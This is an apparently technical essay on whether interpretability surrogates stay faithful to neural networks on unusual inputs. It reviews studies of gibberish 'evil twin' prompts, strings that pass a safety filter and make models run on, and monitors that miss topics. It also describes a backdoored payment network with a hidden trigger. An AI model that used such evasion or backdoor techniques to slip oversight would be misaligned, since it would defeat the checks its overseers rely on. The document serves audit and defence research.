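A mild shift away from the training data may do little harm. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on Wikipedia text outside their training mixture, and the models still predicted text nearly as well from the reconstructions. New combinations of familiar things seem harder. In a toy case in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data paired a first concept with a second and the second with a third, but never the first with the third. Even sparse autoencoders trained with the correct answers failed to reconstruct the missing pair, while a slower method that searches for the best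 features separately for each input succeeded. The transcoder in the worked example has a similar weakness, since it is exact when one number is above zero and wrong when two are.

### New inputs and nonsense

A string of brackets nested 12 deep is new to a network trained on ten, but a person could still work out the right answer. If a string begins with a closing bracket, there is no right answer, although the network will still produce an output. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns against treating such tests as interchangeable, because it found that artificial inputs far from the data and real classes held out of training test different aspects of how a sparse autoencoder generalises. For example, features may correctly stay inactive on unfamiliar inputs but be poor at detecting the concept they stand for.

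Disagreements on new but meaningful inputs matter most for a claim about outputs in use. Users will eventually nest brackets more deeply or write in another programming language, and people often study a surrogate to predict what the network will do on such inputs. An auditor can extend the rule behind the training data to generate deeper nesting or unseen combinations, then search these inputs for disagreements. The auditor also needs to check that the new inputs are valid, which is easy with a rule such as "every bracket closes".

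A disagreement on a nonsense input can still be evidence against a claim about mechanism, as it was at $a = 1.5$. There the network was simple enough to trace the disagreement to a missing step. In a large network, such a disagreement could equally come from leftover random weights that play no part in normal use. To tell these apart, the auditor could move the input gradually back towards a real one and check when the surrogate's outputs and slopes match the network's. If both match long before the input becomes realistic, the disagreement is weak evidence about how the network handles real data. In the absolute-value example, the transcoder's output is wrong at $1.5p$ and $0.9p$ and exact only at $p$, and its slopes are wrong even there.

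## Unnatural prompts that language models still respond to

Some strings that no person can read make a language model give a specific, sensible answer, and often the same string works on other models. Leftover random weights therefore don't account for everything a network does with nonsense. A surrogate that is valid only on fluent text gives no information about how a model responds to these strings.

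### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, asked whether a prompt has to be readable to have its usual effect. They took 100 ordinary instructions and had Vicuna 7B, an open chatbot, write 100 answers to each. For each instruction $p^*$, they then searched for a new prompt $p$ that made the answers $d_1, \dots, d_{100}$ as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the answers to the two prompts:

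$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim p^*}\big[\ln P(d \mid p^*) - \ln P(d \mid p)\big].$$

The first term does not depend on $p$, so only the second affects the search. The search method was GCG, the token-swapping method on which the fluent searches described earlier are based. For comparison, GPT-4 read the same 100 answers and guessed the prompt. The divergences below are measured over whole answers, so they are larger than those for a single token.

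| Original | GPT-4's guess | Divergence | Optimised prompt | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |

GPT-4's second guess drops the request for exactly two ways and adds a garden, so part of its larger divergence comes from a change in meaning.

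When the search started from arbitrary tokens, it found a prompt closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent when it started from GPT-4's guess. Adding a fluency penalty removed many of the strange tokens but also reduced the similarity to the original. The penalised prompt was closer to the original than the unpenalised one in only 30 per cent of cases, but closer than GPT-4's guess in 81 per cent.

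Melamed and colleagues then gave the 100 prompts they had optimised on Vicuna to other chatbots, and GPT-4 rated how well each answer met the original request. On Vicuna, 71 answers got the top rating, compared with 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. These models are long outdated, and the optimised prompts often contain plain words like "aerate soil", which any model could respond to.

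### What the strings are made of

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) optimised 208 such prompts of ten tokens, each of which made Pythia 6.9B produce one particular continuation. They then deleted or replaced tokens to see whether the output changed. About a fifth of the tokens could be deleted without changing it. The last token almost never could, and it usually led into the continuation as naturally as ordinary text does. Some of the other tokens were keywords that only related words could replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The rest were fillers, which could not be deleted but could be replaced with almost anything.

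Melamed and colleagues had found the strings more sensitive to replacements. Replacing a single token with a placeholder for an unknown word usually changed the output more than it did for natural prompts. But the placeholder may itself disrupt the model. Rakotonirina and colleagues instead tried 10,000 common tokens in each position, so their finding is probably more reliable. It suggests that the strings are more like badly damaged language than random noise.

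The prompts may be unreadable because of how the search is done. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that searches return gibberish because the problem is ill-posed, meaning that more than one prompt can produce the desired answer. They sample from the prompts that are plausible given the answer, and report prompts that are both effective and readable. If this holds widely, a search restricted to fluent text can find much of the behaviour that gibberish prompts produce. It may still miss a surrogate's error, because a surrogate can match the network on the readable version of a prompt and fail on the garbled one.

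### Unnatural languages

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for strings that preserve the meaning of a text. They started with its words in random order and exclamation marks scattered among them. They then swapped tokens to raise the probability that a model, when asked to translate the string back, would produce the original text $S$:

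$$\max_x \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \ln P_M(S \mid x, t).$$

The sums run over two models $M$, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and over a set of reconstruction tasks $t$.

There were two tests. SynContextQA has 100 short facts about invented companies and people, so a model can't answer from memory. SimGSM8K has 100 fairly easy school maths problems, for which picking out one keyword is not enough. Each model read a garbled text followed by a question in plain English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with "shuffled" for the search's starting point:

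| Model | Facts: original | Shuffled | Optimised | Maths: original | Shuffled | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (used in the search) | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| Average of five models not used in the search | 98 | 54 | 80 | 88 | 27 | 54 |

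The optimised strings beat the shuffled ones by 26 or 27 points on models that weren't used in the search, so surviving keywords alone can't explain the result. But the strings do depend on those keywords, since performance fell sharply when Duan and colleagues barred the original tokens from the search.

Another of their baselines is less convincing. It kept only the 70 per cent of tokens that most influenced the model, and the model scored between 12 and 25 per cent on the trimmed maths problems. In their printed example, the trimmed problem is missing the number 14, which is needed to solve it.

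Duan and colleagues also tested whether models can learn from such text. They used LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, which is used to turn a raw language model into an assistant. They had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, replaced them with optimised strings and kept the answers unchanged. They trained three models on the result and compared each with a copy trained on the readable instructions. GPT-4o preferred the answers of the model trained on strings 49.8 per cent of the time for Llama 3 8B, 47.1 per cent for Gemma 2 9B and 52.2 per cent for Llama 3 70B, where 50 per cent is a tie.

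The strings contributed less than those near-ties suggest, because most of the benefit can come from the answers alone. On a mixed benchmark, Llama 3 8B scored 55.7 per cent after training on readable instructions, 54.7 on strings and 51.6 on blank instructions. Llama 3 70B scored 76.0, 74.8 and 63.1 respectively. Only the 70B result is good evidence that the model learned much from the strings.

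### Gibberish system prompts

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's question. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that are unrelated to a task but improve a model's performance on it. A language model wrote 24 candidates, and a filter rejected any that mentioned the task's subject. The model then rewrote the five best, and the search repeated this three times. The resulting prompts are fluent but odd, with frequent references to sealed chambers and night watchmen.

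With these prompts, Qwen3.5 27B averaged 73.2 per cent across seven sets of questions, compared with 68.0 per cent with prompts that another tool had tuned to each task. Three smaller models did no better on average with these prompts than with their best conventional prompt. Unlike evil twins, the prompts also transferred poorly between models.

One variant was mostly gibberish, with a few plain words about how to give the answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55.2 per cent with gibberish, 54.4 with the fluent irrelevant prompts and 41.1 with the best general-purpose prompt. Gibberish was much less effective at forcing a particular answer. The model chose option A 56.7 per cent of the time with gibberish and 99.7 per cent with the fluent prompts. The fluent prompts had an advantage in this test because the instructions for writing them suggested hints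 about taking the first path.

Batorski and colleagues conclude that structure without meaning can broadly change a model's behaviour, but their evidence is thin. For two of the smaller models, their GPQA comparison uses a lower score for conventional prompts than the best one reported elsewhere in the paper. Against that best score, gibberish prompts are one point ahead for OLMo 3 7B and 11 points behind for Llama 3.2 1B.

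Even the result for the largest model is open to doubt. With general-purpose prompts, it solved only 47 to 83 per cent of a set of school maths problems, which is surprisingly low for a model of this kind. It may have scored poorly with some of those prompts because it answered in the wrong format or gave no answer. If so, the few plain words in the gibberish prompts, which ask for a direct answer in a fixed form, could account for much of the gain.

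### Runaway answers

Meaningless prompts can also affect a model's behavior. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often random strings make a model write 20,000 tokens or more. To generate a string, they draw 200 random numbers, turn them into 40 points in a small language model's embedding space and replace each point with the nearest token. The strings typically mix several scripts and contain no clear request.

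If fewer than a tenth of the strings cause a runaway answer, the method keeps the tenth with the longest answers, explores similar strings and repeats. Qwen3-14B needed two such rounds, after which 39.4 per cent of the strings reached the limit. The estimate is therefore $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.394 \approx 0.0039$. With the same small model generating the strings, the results were:

| Model | Strings that lead to 20,000 tokens |
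|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.03% |

In nearly all of GPT-5.4's runaway cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance and the user got no text. Some open models wrote that they were stuck or should ask for clarification, then continued for thousands more tokens.

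Eshra and colleagues stress that these are not rates in actual use. The rate depends heavily on how the strings are generated. For Nemotron Nano 9B, it was 0.9 per cent with strings from the small model above and 54.5 per cent with strings from Nemotron's own embeddings.

### Should a safety claim cover such inputs?

One reason to cover unnatural prompts is that attackers choose their inputs, so good average behaviour on ordinary prompts does not protect against someone looking for exceptions. People have used optimised nonsense text to defeat models' safety training. Such strings often transfer between models, so an attacker can develop one on an open model and send it to a closed one. Deployed agents can also encounter strange text without any attacker, because they read server logs, program code and the output of other machines, much of which was not written for people to read.

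On the other hand, almost no ordinary use comes near an evil twin, and there are far too many possible strings for any audit to cover. Developers can also keep such text out. Melamed and colleagues suggest filtering out improbable text or paraphrasing each prompt before it reaches the network, and a surrogate would not need to be right about inputs the network never receives.

Filtering is the better of these objections, but filters miss some of these prompts. When Eshra and colleagues sent their strings to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of them. As the search moved towards longer answers, the blocked share fell to about 30 per cent, because the search favoured strings that got through. A filter for improbable text would reject logs full of random identifiers, which a coding agent needs to read, and would let through the fluent irrelevant prompts, some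 of which control a model's answers more tightly than gibberish does.

There are too many possible strings to check them all, but an auditor can still sample from a well-defined set of them. Each estimate in the table above took between 200 and 3,700 model runs.

### How unusual real text is

Sampling real conversations is a poor way to measure how often a deployed model reads rare kinds of strange text. Eshra and colleagues point to OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves on realistic conversations and is less precise for rarer behaviour. If one conversation in a million contains a string that causes trouble, a sample of 100,000 will probably include none, but a service that handles a billion conversations a day would receive about 1,000 of them.

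Even typing errors can make text unusual for a model. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, and sparse autoencoders for it, on children's stories without typos. When every word of a story contained a typo, nearly 30 per cent more features became active in one of the middle layers.

They then added typos to the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With typos in 5 per cent of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent, and a sparse autoencoder again showed extra active features. GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell from 91.3 to 86.5 per cent, and GPT-4o mini's from 82.1 to 74.9. Raising the share of misspelt words to 75 per cent lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by only another six points. The first 5 per cent did more harm than all the later typos, which is odd, so something else may have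 differed between the clean and altered questions.

Even if the true effect is smaller, people often make typos, so a surrogate tested only on clean prose has not been tested under ordinary use. As with the synonym tests, the extra features alone do not prove that the sparse autoencoder was wrong. Suresh and colleagues treat poor reconstruction as a sign that an input is unusual for the network, while an auditor would have to count it as an error of the surrogate. Both readings can be right. When a surrogate fails visibly on strange text, people at least know not to rely on it there.

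### Testing a surrogate on the same strings

None of these studies measures whether a surrogate and its network give the same outputs on nonsense. To test this with a language model and its replacement model, researchers could make an evil twin of each natural prompt using the network alone, then run the replacement model on both prompts without the correction terms that force a match. The network responds to both prompts in nearly the same way by construction, so if disagreement is low on the natural prompt and high on its twin, the surrogate has missed something that the network does reliably. Shuffled copies of the twins would show how much of the disagreement comes from strange tokens in general.

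The search tunes each twin to the network, so any other model will probably respond to it somewhat less well. An unrelated network is therefore a useful baseline for the surrogate, which would be a poor copy in this respect if it did worse. Gemini Pro, for example, answered three quarters of Vicuna's twins faithfully.

The same runs would show whether the surrogate's features for a subject, such as stars, activate on the twin prompt. If they don't activate while the network writes about star formation, a monitor that relies on those features would fail to detect the topic. For a harmful topic, that failure would matter even if no ordinary user would type the prompt.

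Eshra and colleagues' method could then be used to estimate how common such cases are. Instead of the length of the answer, one would measure the KL divergence between network and surrogate, and estimate how often that divergence exceeds, for example, 1 nat. This requires only the two models' outputs. The estimated rate would apply only to strings generated in the same way. For a claim about a coding agent, building the strings from pieces of real logs and code would make more sense than using random points in an embedding space.

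## The dispute over explanations tied to one distribution

Failures on gibberish refute a claim that a surrogate matches its network on every possible text, but not a claim limited to fluent text. Interpretability researchers disagree about which kind of claim is worth pursuing. In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued publicly about this with Olah, who built the absolute-value example.

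### An argument about very small transformers

The dispute began with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), in which Elhage, Olah and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs as collections of simple rules. A typical rule, called a skip-trigram, raises the score of some next token based on the current token and one earlier token. Elhage and colleagues wrote that people can read these rules from the weights without running the network.

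Shlegeris replied with a counterexample, a tiny language of four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the amounts by which each earlier letter favours T over F as the letter after Q (with any constant preference included in $a$ and $b$). To get all four strings right, the rules would need

$$a + c > 0, \quad b + d > 0, \quad a + d < 0, \quad b + c < 0.$$

Adding the first pair gives $a+b+c+d > 0$, but adding the other pair gives $a+b+c+d < 0$, so no set of skip-trigrams can predict the last letter.

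A one-layer transformer with two attention heads can do this. If B is present, one head attends almost entirely to B and writes nothing. If the string starts with A, it attends to C or D instead, and writes T for C or F for D. The other head handles strings that start with B in the same way. This works because each head has a fixed amount of attention, so strong attention to one token leaves less for the others.

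The effect of a single weight therefore depends on which other tokens are in the text. Shlegeris imagines a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but does nothing in Python files, because there it attends to programming keywords instead. Someone who read its weights one pair of tokens at a time would not see that the keywords turn the head off. He concludes that interpretability research should assume this dependence on data, and he doubts that anyone will understand networks without considering their inputs.

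Olah welcomed the example but drew a different lesson from it. He agrees that data help, just as watching a program run helps someone work out its code. But he wants to know whether networks will be safe off-distribution, on inputs unlike the ones researchers have studied, so he worries more about explanations that hold on a narrow range of inputs and fail elsewhere than about general explanations with gaps.

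He had made this mistake himself. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and he soon found partial explanations. When he returned to the full training data, he saw that the components he had identified did other things, which were often their main function.

Olah calls this investigation very casual, and his account doesn't settle whether he was right about arithmetic. Components can add numbers in a sum and do something else in prose, so a claim limited to sums might have been correct. It would be a mistake to conclude that these are "the arithmetic components" and then delete them to remove the ability, or monitor them for signs of calculation.

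### A global story and an on-distribution story

Olah illustrates the difference with proteins that compete to bind to the same target. The global explanation is a table of how strongly each protein binds, plus the rule that a much stronger binder crowds out a weaker one. The on-distribution explanation is a table of which proteins block which others in practice.

Suppose protein P binds 100 times as strongly as protein Q, and cells normally contain equal amounts of both. P then holds about 99 per cent of the occupied targets, and the on-distribution explanation is simply that P blocks Q. If a drug cuts the amount of P to a thousandth of normal, P's strength times its amount falls from 100 to 0.1, compared with 1 for Q, so Q holds about 91 per cent. The affinity table predicts this change, but the blocking table still predicts that P blocks Q. Someone with the affinities and the usual amounts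 can also work out the blocking table, which doesn't contain enough information to recover the affinities.

Olah acknowledges one advantage of explaining a network on a single distribution. Some of the skip-trigrams in the Anthropic paper looked like bugs, but they count as bugs, rather than just things the network does, only relative to some data or task. An explanation for one distribution can leave them out and be simpler. Leaving them out is risky in a safety audit, because an attacker would look for those bugs.

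The two sides disagree less than this suggests. A Redwood researcher in the discussion, who had skimmed at least 10,000 passages of web text, thought the indirect-object task was marginal to what GPT-2 does. The researcher saw little advantage in studying the task in GPT-2 rather than in a small network trained only on that task. Olah replied that he might even prefer the small network, because a real language model has many overlapping functions that narrow prompts do not reveal.

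### Testing a claim on stated inputs

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns the other position into a procedure. The researcher names a dataset, a behaviour to explain and a hypothesis about which parts of the network compute what. The procedure then randomly swaps activations that the hypothesis implies are interchangeable and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Garriga-Alonso, one of the paper's authors, later ran the worst-case search on three published circuits.

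In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one component checks whether the first number is greater than 3. That component's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should then be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Components outside the hypothesis can take their activations from any input in the dataset. All the swaps happen together, often several layers deep.

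Redwood scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100 per cent is the original network's average loss and 0 per cent is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, two partial hypotheses scored 88 and 84 per cent, and a fuller one that combined them scored 72 per cent. For induction, in which a model continues a repeated passage the way it went before, a simple hypothesis scored 35 per cent and a more complicated one scored 86 per cent.

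The dataset is part of what the hypothesis means. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that replacing its output with enormous numbers would change nothing. Whether it carries such information depends on which inputs the task includes. When a reader proposed swaps that ought to break the behaviour, a team member answered that these might take the network off-distribution. The test could then reject a hypothesis that was right about the distribution it described.

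This is a sound argument about what a test can establish. But Redwood also lists ways in which a dataset can hide errors:

- If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot tell which one a component detects.
- If only one text in the dataset has some property, there is nothing to swap it with, so claims about that property go untested.
- A network may have parts that restrain a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always applies, those parts only do harm, so an explanation that omits them can look complete.

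The last of these should concern a safety auditor most. If the restraining parts stop a network from following a harmful instruction, a dataset of harmless instructions would give no reason to include them in the explanation.

In a later comment on Redwood Research's write-up, Shlegeris said that the method's main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability within months. He now doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy size, and recommends judging methods by their performance on practical tasks. If he is right, Olah's aim is also unlikely to succeed, because a global explanation has to pass every narrow test and others as well.

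### Three forms of fidelity claim

For surrogates, much of the dispute comes down to which inputs a claim covers. With $\epsilon$ for the largest disagreement one is willing to tolerate, $R$ for the stated domain and $P$ for a distribution of inputs, there are three common forms. (Here $\delta$ is a share of inputs and not the error bound that Ladner and Althoff use.)

| Scope | Claim | What refutes it |
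|---|---|---|
| All inputs | $D(f(x), g(x)) \le \epsilon$ for every $x$ | Any one input, including static or gibberish |
| All inputs in $R$ | $D(f(x), g(x)) \le \epsilon$ for every $x \in R$ | Any one input in $R$ |
| All but a fraction $\delta$ | $\Pr_{x \sim P}[D(f(x), g(x)) > \epsilon] \le \delta$ | Too many disagreements in a random sample from $P$ |

Almost no useful surrogate satisfies the claim about all inputs. Certified regions support the claim about $R$, and a search can refute that claim with a single example if people agree that the example is in $R$.

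A single example, however realistic, normally can't refute the claim about a fraction. Testing that claim requires a random sample. If $\delta$ is 0.001, then 3,000 random inputs without a disagreement support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. Ten disagreements among the 3,000 would be strong evidence against it, since a true rate of 0.001 would produce ten or more in only about one in 900 such samples.

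A high score on causal scrubbing establishes none of the three. Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so a surrogate could score 100 per cent while doing worse than the network on some inputs and better on others. The three forms also don't cover claims about mechanism. For example, the absolute-value transcoder's output at $1.5p$ was evidence about its mechanism, even though no training input lay there.

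### Abstention and separate models for parts of the domain

A surrogate can include a check $a(x)$ that returns 1 for inputs in its domain and 0 for the rest. The surrogate outputs $g(x)$ when $a(x) = 1$ and otherwise abstains, so $R$ is the set of inputs that pass the check. Anyone can then run $a$ on a counterexample to find out whether it counts. The search maximises disagreement only among inputs for which $a(x) = 1$.

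Abstaining keeps the surrogate from making unsupported predictions, but it doesn't make the network safer. If the network still acts on a strange request after the surrogate abstains, nobody has evidence about what the network will do. A safety claim therefore requires that the check that makes the surrogate abstain also control the network, by refusing the request or passing it to a person.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) let the explanation vary between parts of the input space. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. The candidate explanations were small causal models, such as one that adds the first two numbers and then the third, and another that starts with the last two.

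The researchers test an explanation by patching between two inputs. For example, while the network is adding 2, 3 and 4, they replace the part of its state that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers with the corresponding part from a run on 5, 1 and 7. If the explanation is right, the network should answer $5 + 1 + 4 = 10$. Faithfulness is the share of such patches that give the predicted answer. In the middle layers, every explanation with a real intermediate step was only partly faithful.

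Pîslar and colleagues therefore assign each input to whichever explanation works for it, and inputs that no explanation fits to a trivial model, which gives the total without specifying the steps. They call the share of inputs with a non-trivial explanation the strength of the hypothesis. In the comparisons they describe for a second task, with 64 logical expressions, no single explanation covered more than half of the inputs at perfect faithfulness, while two combinations covered 75 and 88 per cent. When they required only 80 per cent faithfulness, both single and combined explanations covered all the inputs.

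It is good practice to report strength alongside faithfulness, because either number can be high if the other is allowed to drop. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) made a limited but less precise claim, that a language model "partially realizes" a hypothesised structure. Readers would need an explicit partition of the inputs to check whether the explanation covers a given input.

### Checking inputs at run time

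The partition can be a list for 64 expressions, but open-ended text requires a written or trained detector that can decide whether an input is in the domain, even if that input wasn't used to build the detector.

A trained detector is another network fitted to limited data, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs, as the surrogate can and as the image-validity filters described earlier did. Adding a second detector to check the first doesn't solve this, because the second would also need testing on unfamiliar inputs.

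How much the misses matter depends on who supplies the inputs. Suppose 1 per cent of requests are outside the domain, the detector misses 5 per cent of those, and the surrogate is wrong on 40 per cent of the ones it misses. The resulting error rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.0002,$$

or two requests in 10,000, which may be acceptable. But someone who can test requests in advance will send only those that get past the detector and cause an error, and for that person's requests the rate is close to 1.

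Some checks avoid this weakness because people wrote the rules that determine their behaviour. A short program can verify that every bracket closes and that none is nested more than ten deep, and it works equally well on strings nobody has seen. A form that accepts only listed options is just as dependable. Such checks suit domains that a formal rule can define, but no such rule defines "ordinary English".

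If the surrogate takes little compute to run, the system can also monitor disagreement directly by giving every real request to both models and stopping whenever their answers differ. No one then has to predict which inputs will cause trouble. This works only if disagreements are rare, and like all differential testing it misses mistakes that both models share.

### One safety claim in three settings

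Suppose a company uses a network to approve or hold payments, and claims that the network never approves more than £1,000 without a manager's code. The surrogate is a short list of rules. An auditor can read the rules and confirm that the surrogate never breaks the limit. The argument is then that the network agrees with the surrogate throughout $R$, so the network never breaks the limit there either.

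A search finds a string of gibberish that, when added to a £5,000 request with no code, makes the network approve the request while the surrogate holds it. If the network had instead held some other request that the surrogate approved, this would count against the fidelity claim but not the safety claim. Whether the gibberish refutes the claim depends on the setting.

In the fixed-input case, staff choose one of 40 suppliers, enter a whole number of pounds up to 10,000 and either attach a code or don't. The form allows $40 \times 10{,}000 \times 2 = 800{,}000$ requests, and the auditor can run them all. The string cannot appear in any request, so it does not refute the claim. Redwood's position fits this setting well because the company needs only a narrow claim and the form keeps every request within the domain.

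The company adds a box for notes, and staff begin to paste invoice references into it. If the network wrongly approves 10 per cent of large requests with a pasted reference, and only one large request in 10,000 has one, these errors affect 0.001 per cent of large requests. If a new accounting system then raises the share with a pasted reference to 5 per cent, the error rate rises to 0.5 per cent. A claim that allowed errors on up to 0.1 per cent of large requests would become false, although neither model had changed.

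The gibberish string does not refute the claim about a fraction, because no staff member would type it. But the auditor might have used it to anticipate the problem with pasted references, if both affect the network in the same way. The auditor should look for real text with the same effect, and repeat the count as use of the network changes.

Suppose suppliers can now fill in the text box themselves. A dishonest one can try thousands of strings, and $R$ contains every text that the box accepts, so the gibberish refutes the claim. Its low probability under a language model no longer matters, because the supplier isn't drawing strings at random. A supplier can send text but cannot set the network's activations, so a point in one of Ladner and Althoff's boxes that no text produces would still not refute the claim.

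Olah is therefore right to demand explanations that hold off-distribution when an adversary chooses the inputs and, to a lesser degree, when the way a system is used changes over time. Many systems that start with fixed inputs later let users enter free text.

### A realistic trigger that no search can generate

The claim can also be false in a way that no search can show. Suppose a dishonest developer has trained the network to approve any payment whose note contains one particular reference of 32 hexadecimal digits. The network stores only the result of applying a one-way function to that reference. Such a function is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The network applies it to the reference in each note and compares the result with the stored one.

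There are $16^{32} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible references. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about $10^{22}$ years. Gradients do not help, because a nearly correct reference affects the answer no more than a random one does. The same is true of the much shorter passwords in ContextBench.

The trigger nonetheless looks like every other invoice reference, so a generative prior or a validity filter would accept it as realistic. The claim about all of $R$ is therefore false even before the developer's accomplice sends an invoice containing the trigger, whereas the claim about a fraction holds until then.

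Causal scrubbing would probably miss the backdoor too. The parts of the network that compute the function would be active on every reference, but they would never change the answer on the test data, so swapping their activations would not affect the results. A hypothesis that these parts are unimportant would therefore pass. The backdoor is the best case for Olah's side, because an account of the whole mechanism would have to include a large computation with no apparent purpose, and someone could ask what it was for. Running both models on every request would also catch the payment, since the surrogate would hold it.

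### Narrowing the domain afterwards

If a claim covers only a stated domain, whoever makes it can answer every counterexample by narrowing that domain. The payments company could exclude notes that contain gibberish, and then notes that contain pasted references. These exclusions would keep its claim from ever being false, but the claim would cover fewer and fewer notes.

Pîslar and colleagues' method shows how easily this can happen without bad faith. Their algorithm measures how well each explanation does on each pair of inputs, ranks the inputs by the results and adds them to a part until faithfulness would fall below the chosen level. This guarantees high faithfulness within each part, so only the part's size is informative. That is harmless in their tasks, which allow only 64 or 1,000 inputs, because they tested every one. With open-ended text, an explanation that worked on a random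 half of the sample would also score perfectly on that half, but it might fail on half of all new inputs.

Changing the domain after a failure can be justified. If a surrogate fails on 200 of 10,000 requests and all 200 are in Welsh, it is sensible to limit the domain to requests in English. An auditor can test this limit on fresh data, since a new sample of 10,000 English requests should contain almost no failures if language was the cause. An auditor who only removes the 200 failed requests, without limiting the language, will still see about 200 failures in the next 10,000.

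The company should therefore write down the domain before the search begins, as a rule that an outsider can apply. If the company later changes the domain, it is making a new claim that needs a new search and a new sample, and it should keep a record of the counterexample that prompted the change. It should also report what share of actual requests the domain covers, as Pîslar and colleagues do with their measure of strength.

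Finally, the deployed system has to enforce every exclusion. If the claim leaves out notes with pasted references, the payment form must reject those notes or send them to a person. Staff who need the references will object, which discourages the company from excluding such notes carelessly.
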